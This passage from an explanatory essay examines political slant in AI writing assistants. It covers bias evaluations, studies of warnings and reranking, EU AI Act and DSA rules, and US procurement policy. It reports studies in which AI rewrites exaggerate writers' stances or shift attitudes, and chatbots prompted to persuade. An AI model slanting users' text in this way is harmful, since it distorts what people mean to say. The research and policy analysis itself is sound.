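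People are an imperfect standard too, because they can disagree about whether a rewrite changed a claim's meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, annotators judged that 81.8% of 282 rewritten scientific claims had kept their meaning. This fell to 74.5% for claims that a model had rewritten to impress reviewers. The annotators' agreement was low on one common measure (κ = 0.25) but substantial on another that is less affected when one answer is much more common (0.71). Landlords and tenants will probably disagree about some posts on rents too, so auditors could recruit scorers from both groups and report separately the changes that both noticed.

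### What developers publish

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out a preference for neutral terminology but doesn't list which terms count as politically loaded. The standard also doesn't bind companies that build products on Claude, so their writing assistants may follow different rules.

Anthropic tested models for even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposing political positions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. The tasks included writing persuasive essays, stories and jokes, and assessing evidence. None of the listed tasks involved editing the user's own writing.

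Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading and agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs in a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the models are more consistent than people. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could share a bias. There were also disagreements about what even-handed means. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

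A model can score high on this test and still use very uneven wording. When Phan and colleagues ran it on newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both scored 90%, but both scored below 40% on sentiment consistency. The first test mainly measures whether a model helps both sides equally well, while the second measures differences in rhetoric.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions that cover 100 topics, each from five political perspectives. An AI grader checks the answers for five kinds of bias, including dismissing the user's view, for example by putting her words in scare quotes, and repeating and amplifying her political stance. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and strongly liberal questions had a larger effect than strongly conservative ones.

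OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, up to 2% of those could be biased. Real use presumably includes requests to rewrite text, but OpenAI doesn't report these separately. An edit that strengthens a user's opinion might count as amplifying it, but none of the five categories clearly covers an edit that weakens or reverses one.

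Developers have commercial reasons to publish such scores. Fortune reported that they face new US government procurement rules and that complaints about bias have become a business risk. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a test of whether its models preserve the opinion in a user's draft. Anthropic could add one with little work, because its existing test covers 150 topics from both sides. It could pay people to write a short draft for each side of each topic, have Claude correct the grammar, and publish the push, the pull and the most lopsided word substitutions.

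## Disclosure, user controls and law

An audit may show that an AI editing tool favours one side, but a user about to post the edited text won't know that unless somebody tells them. The company could warn users that the tool sometimes slants text, or show them each change it has made. It could also label the post as edited by AI, though readers still wouldn't know what the user originally wrote.

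### Warning the writer

In late 2025, Röttger and colleagues tested warnings on 669 new British writers, who followed the same steps as the writers in the main study. Three of the four groups had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI's paragraph, and again before choosing between it and their own. One group's message listed two effects that writers tend to welcome, such as clearer writing. Another group's message listed two effects that writers tend to dislike, with wording such as "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". The third group's message listed all four effects.

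Writers who saw no message edited the AI's paragraph 23.1% of the time and preferred it to their own 57.8% of the time. None of the messages reliably changed either figure. With about 500 paragraphs per group, the experiment would probably have detected a rise in editing from 23% to 33%, but not one to 26%. Readers didn't rate these paragraphs, so nobody knows whether the warned writers made better edits.

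The messages described only what AI does on average, so a writer still had to work out whether a particular paragraph was too strong and, if so, which words to change.

In two experiments by Orchinik and Rand, a warning roughly halved the influence of chatbots that argued with people, reducing it by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The warning said that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate. It didn't clearly reduce people's trust in AI in general. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and in the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5.

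These results don't necessarily conflict, because Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes, while Röttger and colleagues measured whether writers edited the text and which version they preferred. A writer could heed the warning, keep her own view and still choose the AI's paragraph because it is clearer. But this can't fully explain the difference, because warnings also failed to stop slanted autocomplete from shifting writers' attitudes.

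Another difference is whether the AI agrees with the user. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots argued against the participant's view, unless she had started near the middle of the scale. A writer who is warned about a polish button more often has to distrust a text she agrees with. The wording may matter too. "AI tends to" makes the bias sound like a side effect, whereas a warning about manipulation suggests that somebody intends it. Researchers could test these explanations by showing Orchinik and Rand's warning to people about to polish a post and then measuring their attitudes.

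### Making the tool exaggerate less

In another study with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, Röttger and colleagues tried to change the AI's text instead. The AI worked from each writer's list of reasons, the kind of input that had produced the most exaggeration. Without any intervention, its paragraphs made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did.

The researchers first added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and telling the model not to distort the writer's stance. The exaggeration then fell slightly, to 6.2 points, but the reduction could be due to chance (*p* = .08).

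A method called reranking worked better. The AI wrote ten versions of the paragraph, and software trained on ratings from the main study predicted where readers would place each one, from 0 (against the proposition) to 100 (in favour). A second program used the list of reasons to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. If *s* is the prediction for one of the AI's versions and *t* is the prediction for the writer's paragraph, the difference in extremity is

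$$\delta = |s - 50| - |t - 50|$$

The software multiplied positive differences by 0.688 and negative ones by 0.448, then chose the version with the smallest weighted difference, ignoring sign. These weights reflect how many writers in the main study objected to seeming more extreme and how many to seeming more moderate. Suppose *t* is 70. A version at 78 gets 8 × 0.688 = 5.5, and a version at 60 gets 10 × 0.448 = 4.5. The software picks the version at 60, even though it is further from 70.

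Reranking cut the exaggeration to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in only 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. The AI had also made writers seem more confident and clearer, and reranking shrank each of these effects by about 27%. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find her confident and clear, so it is hard to reduce one impression without reducing the others.

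Some of the appeal may have been lost because the model wrote the versions for reranking five at a time, which may have made each one slightly worse than a paragraph written singly. Giving some writers a random version from the ten would show how much appeal is lost through the selection itself.

The formula also gives a perfect score to a version that is exactly as extreme as the writer's paragraph but argues for the other side, as when *t* is 70 and the version is at 30. This was presumably rare in the experiment, since the AI had the writer's reasons, but it would matter for a polish button. Comparing *s* with *t* directly would fix it.

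The loss of appeal is harder to fix. If a company tested two versions of a button and kept the one whose text users accepted more often, it would probably keep the one that exaggerates. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to offer less distorting tools unless someone resolves this trade-off.

### Showing the writer what changed

A tool can highlight its edits, as word processors do with tracked changes. This should work well for small corrections. If an assistant fixes three commas and deletes "perhaps", the writer can see the deletion and undo it. Highlighting works badly for a full rewrite because almost everything would be highlighted. For example, "Landlords in this city charge too much" and "Rising rents are putting real pressure on households across our city" share only the word "city".

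For rewrites, a note about how the meaning changed would be more useful, such as "You blamed landlords, but this version leaves out who is charging more." No published experiment seems to have tested whether such notes lead writers to restore what they meant. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers could compare their own paragraph with the AI's and still made few edits, so being able to compare is not enough by itself. With a note, writers would at least not have to find the difference themselves.

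The tool could also offer several versions. Argyle and colleagues' chat assistant did this, but their study had no comparison group that was offered a single rephrasing. Offering several helps only if the versions differ in what they claim. Three versions from one model may all lean the same way, and a writer who picks the best-sounding one may pick the most extreme. The reranking experiment suggests that a model's versions vary in strength, so a tool could label one as cautious and another as forceful.

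The value of asking for the writer's position first depends on what the tool does with the answer. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, the AI distorted readers' impressions most when all it had was the writer's rating of the proposition. The tool would do better to work from the writer's draft and use the rating to check the result. Stating a position may also make the writer hold it more firmly, which might be an advantage here. However, few people would answer a survey question every time they polish an email.

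A tool could instead flag a rewrite when software detects a change in the writer's stance. The software that Röttger and colleagues trained to place paragraphs on the 100-point scale was wrong by 6 points on average, nearly as much as the exaggeration it had to detect. Some of the error might cancel out if the same software scored both the draft and the rewrite, but false alarms would still be a problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 polished posts have really changed their stance. If the software catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will raise 135 flags, 95 of them false. Users would soon learn to ignore the flags. Scoring the politics of private drafts also creates a record of people's opinions, unless the software runs on the user's own device and deletes the scores.

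Keeping the writer's terms avoids most of these problems. The tool could also list any important noun that a rewrite had dropped. Simple software can do this cheaply without judging anyone's stance, and the writer can easily see whether it has worked. The list wouldn't catch a missing "perhaps" unless it also covered words that express doubt.

### Marks and labels under EU law

European law mostly deals with telling readers that AI generated or altered a text. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that offer AI systems under their own name to put a machine-readable mark on text their systems generate or alter, and to provide a way to detect it. Readers won't know the mark is there unless they check the text with a detection tool.

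The duty doesn't apply to standard editing or to edits that don't substantially alter the text or its meaning. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give grammar correction, minor polishing and AI translation as examples that need no mark. Under the guidelines, summaries do need a mark, as does rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning beyond minor corrections.

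The same button can produce text that needs a mark and text that doesn't. Correcting the grammar of "Landlords in this city charges too much" requires no mark, but removing the landlords from the sentence probably does. The provider has to either judge whether each edit changed the meaning, which even careful annotators find difficult, or mark everything. If it marks everything, readers can't tell from the mark whether the opinion changed.

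The guidelines also exclude very short outputs, such as single words and image captions. A suggestion to replace "landlord" with "property owner" would probably need no mark, even if millions of people accepted it.

Article 50 requires visible labels on a narrower range of texts. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI for more than personal purposes, must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The woman who complains about rents on her own account isn't a deployer, and a social network doesn't become one by hosting her post. A tenants' association that published the same text might have to label it.

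The association doesn't need to label the text if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, not just the spelling, and a substantive AI edit after the review cancels the exemption. An editor who approves an article and then presses "polish" may therefore have to label it. But checking the facts wouldn't necessarily reveal a change in emphasis. The tenant wrote that the landlord had thrown her out, but "Our tenancy ended" would pass the check because it is true.

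These duties now apply to both old and new systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, that delayed some of the Act's obligations and gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that this extension didn't cover the other transparency duties. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June, and companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

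### Manipulation and systemic risk

Marks and labels show readers that AI was involved, but they don't require a provider to make its edits less biased. A few other EU rules might require that, if they cover this kind of influence.

| Rule | What it covers | Applies from | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative techniques that materially distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | February 2025 | A small change of attitude may be neither |
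| AI Act, Article 55 | Systemic risks from the most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Slanted edits may not count as a systemic risk |
| AI Act, Annex III | Systems intended to influence elections or voting | December 2027 | Writing assistants have a different purpose |
| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Systemic risks on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | 2023 | Email and word processors fall outside it |

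The ban in Article 5 is the strictest of these rules. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. A company therefore could not defend itself by showing that its tool's bias was accidental, but a regulator would still have to show that the tool distorted people's behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations in opinions about rent caps is unlikely to meet that test, though a tool that secretly favoured one candidate just before an election might.

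Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model has such risks if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased edits are unlikely to qualify as a systemic risk, because the Act's examples concern things like illegal, false or discriminatory content. They may be right about accidental bias, but a deliberate slant could qualify, because the EU's 2025 code of practice for these models lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess.

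Annex III covers AI systems that are meant to influence votes. These systems will have to meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight, but the amendment postponed the requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. An "improve my post" button isn't meant to influence votes, so the requirements wouldn't apply to it even if it did have that effect.

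The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, looks more promising for features such as "Explain this post" on X. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on civic discourse and elections. Article 37 requires independent audits, and Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data to study these risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that slanted edits would count as a systemic risk, because they needn't be false or misleading. However, the European Commission describes the risk as negative effects on civic discourse and elections "including through disinformation", which implies that disinformation isn't the only cause. If a platform's AI systematically strengthened one side's posts, the platform would have some difficulty justifying leaving this out of its risk assessment.

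Article 40 could also supply some of the missing evidence, such as how often people accept rewrites of political posts. But it doesn't require platforms to run experiments, and researchers may have trouble getting the data. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act, partly because X had not given researchers proper access to public data. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite opposition from large technology companies as a reason to doubt that anyone will enforce these rules effectively.

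### American purchasing rules

The United States government has tried to influence the political slant of language models' output through its purchases. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the order, developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office followed with guidance for agencies in December 2025.

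The order covers only what the government buys, though a company may find it easier to sell everyone the same model. It also covers only intentional bias, and the slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues found in ordinary edits was probably an unintended result of training. If a federal employee's writing assistant weakened every argument against gun control, the order wouldn't apply unless the developer had intended it.

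The order also shows how hard it is for a government to define neutrality. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models must not favour. Officials might disagree about whether an assistant that suggests "firefighter" for "fireman" is following ordinary modern English or favouring an ideology.

### Whether new duties are justified

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law leaves a severe accountability gap, since an AI system that biases how millions of users express their opinions is still legal. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* quotes one of them, Sandra Wachter, describing this as a form of influence that "the law has yet to catch up with". They are right that no rule clearly requires a provider to test whether its edits preserve the writer's opinion. They go too far when they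 call existing frameworks powerless, because their own legal analysis finds it unclear how judges would apply the Digital Services Act. (They also describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024.)

Researchers have not yet established whether biased edits affect civic discourse or voting. This is the best argument against new legal duties. The clearest effects on writers' attitudes come from deliberately slanted autocomplete, and there is no direct evidence about ordinary rewriting. A legislature that acted now might impose costs on small software companies to prevent an effect that turns out to be negligible. But companies hold most of the data that could settle the question, so the evidence may not come until they choose to look for it.

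A law that required every edit to preserve a writer's exact stance could also limit free expression, since she may want a tool that makes her sound angrier or more diplomatic than she would on her own. Compulsory labels could hurt people who need help with their writing. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made readers much more likely to take the writer for a native English speaker. A label on every edited text might take that advantage away from an immigrant who used AI only to say clearly what she already thought.

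Who defines neutral wording is less of a problem for edits than for chat replies, because the writer's own draft can serve as the standard. A law could require large providers to measure how far their tools shift drafts written from each side of an issue, and to publish the results along with the terms their tools most often replace. Users could then decide whether they mind, and no official would have to approve a vocabulary. Regulators would still need to choose the topics and supply the test drafts, since a provider could otherwise pick ones on which its tool does well.
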